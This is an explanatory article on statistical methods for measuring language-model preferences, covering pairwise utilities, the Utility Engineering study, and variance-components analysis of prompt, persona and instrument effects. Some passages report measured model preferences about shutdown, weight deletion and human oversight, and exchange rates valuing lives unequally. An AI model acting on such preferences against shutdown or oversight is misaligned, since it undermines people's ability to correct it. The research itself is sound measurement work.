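# Separating noise, prompt effects and context effects in studies of language model preferences

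## What does a preference study of a language model measure?

In a preference study of a language model, researchers ask the model to choose between options, rank them or rate them, and infer from its answers which options it favours. The options can be almost anything that can be described in a sentence, such as gifts, government policies, countries or tasks. Safety researchers run these studies to find out whether a model leans towards outcomes that its developers never intended. Others use them to audit models for bias, or to find out whether a model has interests that people ought to respect. All of these studies collect *elicited preferences*, which are the options a model chooses, or ranks or rates higher, when a researcher asks it. The term covers only the model's answers, and researchers disagree about whether something stable in the model produces them, because the same model often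 answers differently by chance or when the wording, language or surrounding task changes.

### How a model comes to answer "A"

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model selects one. A setting called temperature controls the selection. At temperature 1 the software samples from the probabilities as the model computed them, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token. If a model answers a question with "A" with probability 0.7, asking it that question twenty times at temperature 1 will produce about fourteen "A"s.

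One answer is therefore weak evidence of the probability behind it, so most researchers ask many times and count the answers. A repeat of exactly the same prompt under the same settings is a *replicate*. *Social Priors* (2026) instead reads the model's probabilities for the two letters directly. This removes sampling variation completely, but it requires access to the probabilities and a model that answers immediately. If the model reasons in writing first, the final letter depends on that reasoning, which also varies from run to run. Both methods give a probability for one exact prompt.

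### Ways of asking

Early studies gave models questionnaires written for people, such as opinion surveys, personality inventories and political tests. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results depended on the language of the prompt, the permitted form of answer, the order of the questions and the answer options. Models also struggle to apply an absolute rating scale consistently, so a 7 in one answer may not mean the same as a 7 in the next.

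A *forced pairwise choice* is a question that makes the model pick one of two options. It needs no shared scale, and it makes position effects easy to handle because the researcher can put each option first half the time. This is an example of *counterbalancing*, which means presenting options or questions in every order equally often to measure order effects or average them out.

In most pairwise studies, the model's choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models pick one of two tasks and then start work on it. In one experiment, the two tasks were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting temperatures or inventing metaphors. Models picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Economists call choices with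 real consequences revealed preferences, as opposed to stated ones. It is unclear what the consequence means for a model, and Wang and colleagues sidestep the question by treating a preference as only a disposition to choose.

### From choices to utilities

A *utility* is a number fitted to each option so that higher numbers predict more frequent choice. The two standard ways of fitting it are Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, from 1927, and the related Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which asks a model to choose between educational ideas, traces its method to Thurstone and also mentions Bradley and Terry.

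Thurstone's model supposes that the worth of each option to the chooser wobbles around an average. Option x has a mean μx and a variance σx², the wobble follows a bell curve, and the chooser takes whichever option happens to stand higher at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a distance into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 0.5, and a distance of 1 gives about 0.84. The Bradley–Terry model uses a single score θ per option and a slightly different curve:

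P(x over y) = e^θx / (e^θx + e^θy)

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a mug in 16 of 20 replicates, and a horse over the kayak in 14 of 20. Setting every variance to ½ simplifies the arithmetic, because the square root of the sum of two variances is then 1. The kayak's share against the mug is 0.80, and Φ(0.842) = 0.80, so the kayak's utility is 0.842 above the mug's. The horse's share against the kayak is 0.70, which puts the horse 0.524 above the kayak. With the mug at zero, the utilities are 0, 0.842 and 1.366. They also predict the result for the untested pair. Φ(1.366) is 0.91, so the model should pick the horse over the mug about 18 times in 20. Bradley–Terry uses the logarithm of the odds instead. Adding ln(16/4) = 1.386 and ln(14/6) = 0.847 gives 2.234, which predicts a share of 0.90, nearly the same as the first prediction even though the two scales have different units.

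If the model does pick the horse about 18 times, one scale describes all three choices well. If it mostly picks the mug, its choices form a cycle, and no set of utilities can reproduce them. Researchers test how well one scale fits by leaving some pairs out of the fitting and counting how often the fitted utilities correctly predict which option the model favours. This held-out accuracy is a common measure of how coherent a model's preferences are.

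Both formulas treat every irregularity as random noise around one ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption on seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked about every pair in four sets of 50 items, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. In nearly all cases the irregularities were too systematic to be independent noise around a single ordering, even with wording and order held constant. One model, asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Thurstone's formula with a separate variance for each option allows more irregular shares than the equal-noise models in this test, but it cannot produce a cycle like this either. A formula that fits well can still be a useful summary of such choices,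 but the fit does not establish that the model has one ordering.

### "Utility Engineering"

Most later work responds to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025), a paper from the Center for AI Safety and two universities. The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and asked 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) to choose between pairs of them. The prompt described the two options as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers collected 20 replies per pair at temperature 1, ten with the options in each order.

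Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The procedure starts with a small random set of pairs, fits Thurstone utilities, and then picks new pairs of outcomes that have similar utilities and few comparisons so far. It refits the utilities after each batch. The main experiments used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, to estimate 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

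Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found that coherence grows with scale. The utilities' accuracy on held-out choices rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (the correlation was 0.76), and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The conference version of the paper added a comparison with random answers. Utilities fitted to coin flips predicted 50.3% of held-out choices, against 92.0% for utilities fitted to the answers of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. The researchers concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also computed exchange rates from the utilities, which implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

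The coherence result has held up. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the elicitation on seven newer models and got a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4%. Wang and colleagues again found that coherence rose with capability when models had to do the tasks they chose. The evidence for the exchange rates is weaker. Held-out accuracy measures only whether the winning option was predicted correctly, so predicting that an option wins 51% of the time counts as correct even if it wins 99% of the time. An exchange rate depends on the size of the gaps between utilities, which held-out accuracy barely tests.

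Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities also predict the quality of a model's work. They told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, then had judges compare the results blind. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect differences in effort. On these tasks at least, the fitted utilities described the model's choices between options but had no visible effect on its work.

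### What the robustness checks varied

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to see whether wording mattered. They translated the questions into six languages besides English, altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They also rephrased the question, replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after long, unrelated software-repair logs. For each variation, they refitted the utilities and correlated them with those from the other versions. The correlations were high throughout, and stayed above 0.99 when the temperature changed.

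Option order mattered in some pairs. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever came first, but its choice no longer depended on the order when the sum was raised to $10,000 or lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie, and averaging over both orders improved the fit across many models. Their interpretation is plausible for pairs like this one, but the better fit doesn't prove it, because averaging would also help if models simply had a bias towards one position that showed only where preferences were weak. Wang and colleagues, who found large position biases in several models, estimated the bias as a separate term in the Bradley–Terry model.

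All these checks kept the basic question the same. The model always answered as itself, about states of the world in the abstract, and no task depended on its answer. Even when the question followed software logs, it had nothing to do with the software. The checks also changed one thing at a time, so they could not show, for example, whether a translation matters more under one phrasing than another.

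The correlation is also insensitive to some changes in preferences. Across 500 outcomes ranging from a coffee mug to global devastation, it stays high as long as the extremes keep their positions, even if many neighbouring outcomes swap. It doesn't change at all if every value is multiplied by the same factor. These limits may partly explain why the language check looks so different from the result in *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), where switching the prompt from English to another language usually raised the amount of money models accepted for an inconvenience, sometimes by up to two orders of magnitude. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

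In one experiment in the same paper, the prompt opened with a line such as "You are Joe Biden". The correlation between the utilities of two simulated politicians ranged from 0.98, for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, down to 0.13, for Sanders and Donald Trump. A model told to play someone else should answer differently, so this is not a failure of the method. But it shows that one added sentence can change the utilities substantially, which typing errors and translation had not done. Trhlik and colleagues later changed the task around the question without changing the model's identity, and this also shifted the exchange rates.

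### One preference under eight conditions

An invented example shows why it matters which conditions a study varies. A researcher asks a model whether a town should fund a library or a football pitch. She asks in English and in Spanish, using two *prompt templates*, each with a fixed wording and layout into which she inserts the options. Half the time she also gives the model a *persona*, a character or identity to adopt, by telling it to be a football coach. The other half she gives it no persona. She runs each prompt thousands of times, so chance has little effect on the results. The table gives the share of answers that favour the library.

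| Persona | Language | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 90% | 80% |
| None | Spanish | 80% | 70% |
| Football coach | English | 30% | 20% |
| Football coach | Spanish | 40% | 30% |

Template, persona and language are *facets*, conditions of measurement that could have been different. Another facet is the *deployment context*, the task the model is carrying out when it makes the choice, such as writing a news article. The table comes from a *crossed design*, in which the researcher tests every option under every combination of conditions. If she had started from the top left cell and changed only the template or only the language, she would have seen the library's share fall from 90% to 80% and called the preference robust, but changing the persona reverses it. An *interaction* occurs when the difference between two options depends on the condition. The effect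 of one facet on that difference can also depend on another facet. Spanish lowers the library's share by ten points without a persona and raises it by ten with the coach, so language appears to have no effect when the results are averaged over personas.

Someone who asks which project the model prefers might want to know which one it picks under a particular template, persona and language. In the top left cell, it picks the library 90% of the time.

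Or the person might want the average over a stated set of contexts. With equal weight on all eight cells, the library gets 55%, which looks like indifference, although no cell lies between 40% and 70%. If nine in ten real uses involve no persona, weighting the cells to match gives 75%. Both figures are correct, but they have different *estimands*. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the set of contexts it is meant to cover. A study that reports "the model's preference" without naming the contexts has not fully defined its estimand.

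The claim that a model has values of its own requires stronger evidence, a preference that stays the same in every context. The library result does not meet this standard. But if the researcher added a car park to the list and it lost to both other projects in all eight cells, that ordering would be a candidate for a *preference core*, the part of a model's preferences, if any, that stays the same across contexts. A different ordering in a ninth condition would rule it out.

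## How can the variation in answers be split into its sources?

The library example had two options and eight conditions, so its pattern was visible in a small table. With fifty options and dozens of conditions, a researcher needs a calculation, usually variance-components analysis. This divides the total variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) among possible causes. A *variance component* is the part it attributes to one facet or a combination of facets. The researcher can also use the components to work out which additional data would make a ranking of the options more dependable.

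Psychologists call this approach generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for uses such as educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends partly on who marks the paper and which questions it contains. In a preference study, the options are like the pupils, and the templates and personas are like the markers and questions.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose the researcher adds the car park to her list and asks the model to rate each project from 1 to 5. Ratings are easier to start with than choices because every option gets its own score. She uses one template and repeats each question so many times that chance hardly affects the averages.

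| Persona | Library | Football pitch | Car park | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Football coach | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The overall mean is 3.4. A *main effect* is the average for one option or condition minus that mean. The library's main effect is +0.4. The coach's is +0.2, because the model rates projects a little higher on average when it plays the coach.

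If main effects explained everything, the model without a persona would give the library 3.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 3.6. It gives 4.2, and the remaining 0.6 is the interaction between the library and the absence of a persona. The same calculation leaves −0.5 for the pitch and −0.1 for the car park. In the coach's row, the remainders have the opposite signs. These interactions put the library first without a persona and the pitch first with the coach persona. The persona's main effect adds the same amount to every project in a row, so it cannot change their order.

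### The full model

With several templates and repeated calls, the researcher can write each single rating y as a sum:

y = μ + α(o) + τ(t) + π(p) + ατ(o,t) + απ(o,p) + τπ(t,p) + ατπ(o,t,p) + ε

Here μ is the overall mean, and α, τ and π are the main effects of option o, template t and persona p. The terms with two Greek letters are two-way interactions. The three-way interaction ατπ covers anything specific to one combination of option, template and persona. The residual ε is the noise that differs between replicates.

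This is a mixed-effects model, with both fixed and random effects. A fixed effect, such as μ, is a number the researcher estimates directly. She treats the random effects as draws from distributions with a mean of zero and estimates the variance of each distribution. The model above has seven of these variances plus the variance of the noise. Each added facet doubles the number of possible combinations. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crossed patients with models, templates, answer formats and one further facet, which produced 31 components.

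### Estimating the variances

The averages in the researcher's table contain noise, which adds to their variance. If single ratings have a noise variance of 0.200, averages of four ratings will have a variance of 0.050 even when the model's underlying tendency is the same in every cell. The traditional method, analysis of variance, subtracts this expected noise. If the cell averages still have a variance of 0.080 after she removes all main effects and two-way interactions, she assigns 0.050 to noise and 0.030 to the three-way interaction. She then estimates the two-way interactions, and then the main effects, in the same way.

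Subtraction sometimes produces a negative estimate, although a variance cannot be negative. The depression study reported such estimates as zero. Such a zero means the component was too small for the design to detect, and its true value may well be above zero.

Many researchers now use restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the variances that make the observed data most probable, but it tends to pick values that are too small because it treats the estimated mean as if it were the true one. Five measurements always lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so in the simplest case the estimate from five measurements is on average a fifth too low. REML corrects this by using only the differences in the data that do not depend on the fixed effects. It also copes with missing cells, which the subtraction method does not. In lme4, a package for the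 statistical language R, the full model takes one command:

`lmer(rating ~ 1 + (1|option) + (1|template) + (1|persona) + (1|option:template) + (1|option:persona) + (1|template:persona) + (1|option:template:persona))`

No method can estimate a variance well from very few levels. Suppose a researcher measures the main effects of five randomly chosen personas without noise. If those effects follow a bell curve, the variance she calculates will fall between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true value in 95% of studies. With thirty personas, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 1.6 times. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had this problem when it tested whether safety scores distinguish models dependably as the benchmark and the surrounding software change, because only five models had complete data. The coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

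Having few personas does less harm to estimates of interactions than to estimates of the persona main effect. Twenty options under five personas give 19 × 4 = 76 independent pieces of information about the option × persona variance, but only four about the persona main effect. The count of 76 assumes that options respond to a persona independently of each other. If the coach persona raises every sports-related option together, the study has fewer than 76 independent pieces of information.

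### How dependable is the ranking?

Consider an invented study of many options, again rated from 1 to 5, with these components:

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Option | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| Option × template | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Option × persona | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| Noise in a single call | 0.200 | 0.45 |

Assume for now that the three-way interaction is zero. The researcher ranks the options by their average ratings. Anything that affects options differently can disturb the ranking, but each disturbance shrinks as the averages cover more levels of the facet behind it. For T templates, P personas and R repeats in each cell,

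error variance = V(option × template)/T + V(option × persona)/P + V(option × template × persona)/(T × P) + V(noise)/(T × P × R)

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects stable differences between options and not measurement conditions:

coefficient = V(option) / (V(option) + error variance)

The coefficient also predicts how well a study would replicate. If a second team ran a study of the same size with newly drawn templates and personas, the correlation between the two sets of averages should roughly equal the coefficient.

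Suppose the researcher makes 100 calls per option. If she uses one template and one persona for all of them, the error variance is 0.006 + 0.030 + 0.200/100 = 0.038, and the coefficient is 0.040/0.078 = 0.51. If she splits the same 100 calls across five templates and five personas, with four repeats of each combination, the error variance falls to 0.0012 + 0.0060 + 0.0020 = 0.0092, and the coefficient rises to 0.81.

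| Templates | Personas | Repeats | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.0380 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 0.0332 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.0092 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.0056 | 0.88 |

With these invented numbers, adding personas helps much more than adding templates, because the option × persona variance is five times the option × template variance. Published estimates of the persona component differ widely, so researchers have to measure it for their own options and personas.

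The first design also makes the results look more precise than they are. The researcher would calculate a standard error of √(0.200/100) = 0.045 rating points for each option from the spread of 100 repeats. The actual error has a standard deviation of √0.038 = 0.195, more than four times as large. Making 10,000 calls would reduce the calculated standard error to 0.0045, but the standard deviation of the actual error would still be 0.19.

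With only one persona, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.040/(0.040 + 0.030) = 0.57, however many templates and repeats the study uses. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same kind of limit in benchmarks where one language model, the judge, scores the answers of others. When judges disagree about which systems are better, adding questions cannot remove the error from using a single judge. On the benchmark MT-Bench, two judges reached a coefficient of 0.75 with 30 questions, while a single judge needed 77 and could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

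### Why one call per cell is not enough

The last row of the table has the highest coefficient and only one call per cell. That coefficient depends on the assumption that the three-way interaction is zero, which a study with one call per cell cannot check. If the football pitch gets a surprisingly high rating from the coach under template 7, the cause may be that combination or it may be chance. The only way to find out is to repeat the call under the same conditions, because an effect of the combination will recur and a chance result probably won't.

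Without replicates, the analysis cannot separate the highest-order interaction from noise. The depression study had this limitation, and so did *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), in which 16 models rated classroom transcripts. That paper analysed the errors by transcript, rubric item, model and prompt, and its leftover term combined the four-way interaction with noise.

The combined figure is enough to calculate the precision of another study with one call per cell, but not to decide whether to repeat calls. Suppose the 0.200 in the example is half three-way interaction and half noise. With five templates, five personas and four repeats, the coefficient drops only from 0.81 to 0.77. With one template, one persona and 100 repeats, it drops from 0.51 to 0.23, because all the repeats share the same combination of template and persona. A study with one call per cell would give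 0.200 whether the figure was all noise or half interaction. A sensible compromise is to estimate the noise from repeated calls in a small pilot, then use the main study's calls to cover more templates and personas.

Each repeat also has to be a new reply from the model. When Anand first collected judgments, the service that passed requests to the models reused stored replies, so 99.8% of the repeat cells contained an exact copy and the noise variance came out as zero. Anand discovered the problem from the identification codes on the replies. A preference study that uses such a service could make the same mistake.

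### Rankings and absolute scores

The main effects of template and persona do not appear in the error formula. If the coach persona adds 0.2 to every rating, the differences between options stay the same, and so does their ranking. The template × persona interaction is absent for the same reason.

They do matter if the researcher wants to report a level, such as "the model rates the library at 3.8", or to check whether an option passes a threshold. The error variance for absolute scores therefore also includes V(template)/T, V(persona)/P and V(template × persona)/(T × P). Suppose the main effects in the invented study have variances of 0.010 for templates and 0.050 for personas, with no interaction. With five templates, five personas and four repeats, the coefficient is 0.65 for absolute scores and 0.81 for the ranking. With one template, one persona and 100 repeats, it is 0.29 for absolute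 scores and 0.51 for the ranking.

The same gap appears in real data. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, differences between calls that the models agreed on made up 34% of the variance, and another 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others. That second part is a main effect, so it doesn't change the ranking of calls. When scores were averaged over the seven models, ten of the 13 measures reached a coefficient of 0.80 as rankings, but only five did as absolute scores.

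Pairwise choices remove these main effects automatically. If a study compares every pair of options equally often, the average win rate across options is exactly half under every template and persona. Pairwise studies are therefore good for ranking options, but they cannot show whether a persona makes the model like everything more.

### Fixed and random facets

All the calculations so far treat template and persona as *random facets*, meaning that the researcher regards the levels she tested as a sample from a larger population and wants conclusions that hold for all of it. If she cares only about the levels she tested, the facet is *fixed*.

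The distinction can change the result substantially. Suppose that in the study with one template, one persona and 100 repeats, the persona condition is "none". A researcher who wants to know about personas in general gets a coefficient of 0.51. A colleague who only wants to know what the model prefers without a persona can count the option × persona variance as part of the preference he is measuring. If the option × persona effects are of typical size in the no-persona condition, he gets a coefficient of (0.040 + 0.030)/0.078 = 0.90 from the same ratings.

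*New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announcement of its publication AI 800-3, makes a parallel distinction for benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the specific questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. In NIST's analysis of 22 models, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they accounted for the selection of questions. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the benchmark without differing reliably on similar questions in general. A preference study can likewise distinguish a model's score on the prompts tested from its score on prompts of that kind.

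A random facet needs a population whose members are *exchangeable*, meaning that the researcher has no reason in advance to expect one to behave differently from another. For prompt variants to be exchangeable, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires that they give the same instruction, ask for the same form of answer and involve the same style of reasoning, and that none be systematically better. The paper treats prompt wordings and test items as random, but temperature and the choice of model as fixed, because there is no meaningful population of temperatures to sample from.

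Paraphrases of one question meet this standard fairly well, but personas often don't. A football coach, a nurse and an accountant could be treated as a sample of occupations, but "no persona" is a different kind of condition and probably the one most users encounter. It makes more sense to report the no-persona results separately and treat occupation as a random facet among the remaining personas. It also makes sense to report deployment contexts separately, unless the researcher can say which population of tasks her examples represent.

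Prompts can also share parts, in which case they are not independent samples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations), used 36 prompt wrappers made by combining six versions of one part with six versions of another. Treating the wrappers as 36 independent draws gave a coefficient of 0.63, while accounting for the six-by-six structure gave 0.26. Preference studies that combine a few introductions with a few question wordings can likewise overstate their dependability if they treat each combination as independent.

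### Choices instead of ratings

The linear model suits ratings. When the only possible answers are A and B, the linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. The noise is also no longer a separate quantity, because an answer with probability p always has variance p(1 − p). The logistic version solves both problems by modelling the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.

For a forced pairwise choice, the log-odds depend on the difference between the two options. The log-odds of picking option i over option j under template t and persona p are

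[α(i) − α(j)] + [ατ(i,t) − ατ(j,t)] + [απ(i,p) − απ(j,p)] + [ατπ(i,t,p) − ατπ(j,t,p)] + β

where β is a bias towards whichever option comes first. The main effects of template and persona apply to both options, so they cancel in the subtraction. Without the interactions and β, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with α in the role of the score θ. The extra terms let the score of each option shift from one template or persona to the next.

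The relative size of the components depends on whether variance is measured on the probability or log-odds scale. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.94 to 0.99 adds 1.84. Messing had three judge models decide whether responses to 141 safety prompts were safe, and the responses passed 94% of the time. Disagreement between judges about particular items was the largest component on both scales, making up 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale. A statement such as "personas explain 40% of the variance" is therefore incomplete without the scale, especially if the model answers most questions almost unanimously. Messing considers the linear model adequate when the probabilities lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.7.

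NIST recommends this family of statistical models, called generalized linear mixed models, for analyzing benchmarks. They can reveal differences that an average hides. For example, a group of language models scored about 83% on both a set of reasoning problems about tables of penguins and a set about logical fallacies. When asked the same question repeatedly, the language models answered more consistently on the penguin problems than on the fallacy problems, but their success varied more from one penguin question to the next. The library's 55% average also hid a reversal between personas.

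### What happens when a study leaves a facet out

Messing studied evaluation pipelines, in which language models label or score text, rather than models' own preferences, but the statistical problem is the same. A researcher usually picks one prompt, one judge model and one temperature, and calculates a standard error from the spread across items. Messing models all of these facets and their two-way interactions, and estimates the variances by REML from a crossed pilot. He then projects the error for designs not yet run by dividing each variance by the planned number of levels, as in the example above.

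Messing tested how far off the naive standard error is, using 45 combinations of prompt, temperature, and judge or tested model in each of three areas. For each combination, Messing calculated one 95% interval from the naive standard error and another from the standard error implied by the full set of components, then checked whether each interval contained the average over all combinations or, for MMLU, the average for the model under test.

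| Area | Naive standard error too small by | Naive intervals containing the target | Corrected intervals containing the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of political ideology | 41% | 49% | 93% |
| Safety classification | 43% | 80% | 93% |
| MMLU questions | 57% | 93% | 93% |

The MMLU row has the largest underestimate, but this did not reduce coverage. Wording happened to have little effect on two of the three models tested, so most of the narrow intervals still contained the right value. Adding items does not solve the problem. In a simulation with moderate effects of prompt, judge and temperature, the coverage of naive intervals fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000, as the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

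The political example comes closest to a preference study. Four models wrote responses on five dimensions of ideology, and three judge models assessed how conservative the responses were, either rating them from 1 to 5 or comparing two at a time. Each method took 54,000 calls. With ratings, 72% of the variance came from differences between responses within the same ideological dimension, and less than 1% from the main effect of wording. With comparisons, 13% came from differences between responses, 31% from noise, and 50% from disagreement between judges, in general or about particular items. The two methods also asked the question differently, so the answer format may not account for the whole change.

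Messing left the comparisons out of the table above because the judges had no common answer to estimate. Depending on prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku picked the first response 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. The overall average of 34% describes the group poorly, and a wider interval around it would not fix that. Averaging over personas with opposite preferences has the same problem.

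The small share of variation attributed to wording is probably too low for prompts in general, because Messing had a language model write the variants as close paraphrases, and treats the estimates as a lower bound. In simulations, the projected error variance stayed within 9% of the true value when effects were correlated or scores had extreme outliers. A pilot with 4,050 calls identified the same largest component as the full study, but it underestimated the projected error variance for ratings by about a quarter.

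Messing simulated a less noisy and a noisier model and used the variance components of one to plan a study of the other. The projected error was off by 55% to 154%, but the recommendation about what to add to the study was still right about nine times in ten. A preference researcher might therefore take advice such as "add personas before repeats" from an earlier study, but she should estimate her error bars on the model she is testing.

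### Applying the method to preferences

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied generalizability theory to preferences themselves. Earlier preference studies had used different models, options and ways of asking, and had reached conflicting results. Hung kept the models and options the same and varied only the instrument, meaning the question format. The options were 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare, such as shutdown, repetitive work or losing memories between conversations.

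Of the five instruments, one was a forced choice, one asked the model to predict its own choice, and one asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. In the other two, the model collected points until the attached penalty became too high, with the penalty described in numbers in one and in words in the other. Hung tested eight models on every outcome with every instrument, five times each. The analysis needs a score in every cell, and three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers, so the results cover the other five models.

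| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 18.6% |
| Noise between repeats | 31.1% |

The remaining components are zero because Hung first put the scores for each model and instrument on a common scale. The model × outcome row represents the distinctive preferences that a model shows whatever the instrument. The row below it represents distinctive preferences that appear only with a particular instrument, and it accounts for 87.6% of the variation in the two rows combined. To check this figure, Hung simulated 200 studies with no instrument effect. Sampling error alone produced an average share of 28% in these studies, and never more than 44%.

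With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient for a model's distinctive preferences is 0.35. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

These results concern what sets one model apart from the others, so the 88% attributed to the instrument does not apply to a model's whole ranking of the outcomes. Anyone asking how one of these models ranks the outcomes should also count the ordering that all five share as part of the preference. Hung's variances then give a coefficient of about 0.65 with five instruments and 0.27 with one, the design that most studies use. The single-instrument value is still poor, but it is much better than the 0.10 that Hung calculates for distinctive preferences with one instrument and five repeats.

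The figure of 38 instruments also depends on the instruments being exchangeable, which is doubtful here. Across the outcomes, the forced choice and the model's prediction of its choice correlated at 0.99, so they are almost the same instrument. The two cost-based instruments correlated at 0.86. The forced choice correlated with them at 0.01 and −0.29, although Hung could not completely rule out that a reversed scale caused the negative correlation. Another 33 variations on these formats would add much less information than 33 different formats.

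Hung also calculated a separate coefficient for each outcome. The coefficient for human oversight was 0.89, which suggests that the models differ in their attitude to oversight and that these differences persist when the instrument changes. The coefficient was zero for four outcomes, including memory loss and the deletion of a model's weights (the numbers that define it). Each estimate is based on only five models, so the order of the outcomes could easily change with a larger sample.

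## How much of the variation is chance?

Differences between repeats of the same question accounted for 31% of the variation that Hung measured in five models' answers. Researchers can measure this *replicate noise* by sending the same prompt again, and can reduce it as far as their budget allows. In a small study, however, they can easily mistake it for an effect of wording or persona. Many set the temperature to zero to remove the noise, but this mostly hides it.

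### How many repeats are enough?

If a model picks the library with probability p and the researcher asks n times, the observed share has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true share of 70%, the standard error is 0.145 with 10 repeats and 0.046 with 100. The library will fail to win a majority about 15% of the time with 10 repeats and almost never with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls, and reducing it to 0.02 would take 525 calls.

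Comparisons need more data. Suppose the library gets 70 votes out of 100 under one template and 60 out of 100 under another. The standard error of the difference is 6.7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. If the researcher tries ten templates with 100 calls each, she should expect a gap of about 14 points between the highest and lowest shares even if wording has no effect.

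The formula also fails when every reply agrees. If a model picks the same option in all ten replies, the standard error is zero, yet a model that picks that option 74% of the time would produce this result about one time in 20. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 72% to 100% in this case.

Mazeika and colleagues collected ten replies per prompt, which is few for a single pair, but each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs on average, so its utility was based on several hundred replies. Even so, GPT-4o's fitted utilities changed more with the number of samples than with the temperature.

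### Chance in written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, much of the random variation in its answer arises during the reasoning. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) restarted replies from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, at each token to see where the text would lead. In many replies, the likely answer changed abruptly at a single token, sometimes just a punctuation mark. By the time the model reached its final answer, the earlier text had made that answer almost certain.

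A model's choice can settle long before its reasoning ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the eventual answer usually jumped at one sentence. The jump often came after 13–23% of the tokens in a Gemma 4 model from Google, and after 43–68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models often questioned or rechecked the answer afterwards, but this had little effect on it.

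Those were maths, logic and science problems, and the analysis kept only cases where reasoning had helped. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) studied a model that had to cooperate with or betray an opponent over repeated rounds, but its decision typically did not settle until 98% of the way through the reasoning. Decisions can therefore settle early but don't always, and it is unclear how often they do in preference questions.

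No matter when a model settles on a choice, each replicate has to include a new reasoning trace. Suppose 70% of its traces lead to the library and 30% to the football pitch, and each trace makes the matching answer letter 99% likely. A researcher who generates one trace and samples the final letter 100 times will find the library chosen about 99% or about 1% of the time, rather than the true rate of about 70%.

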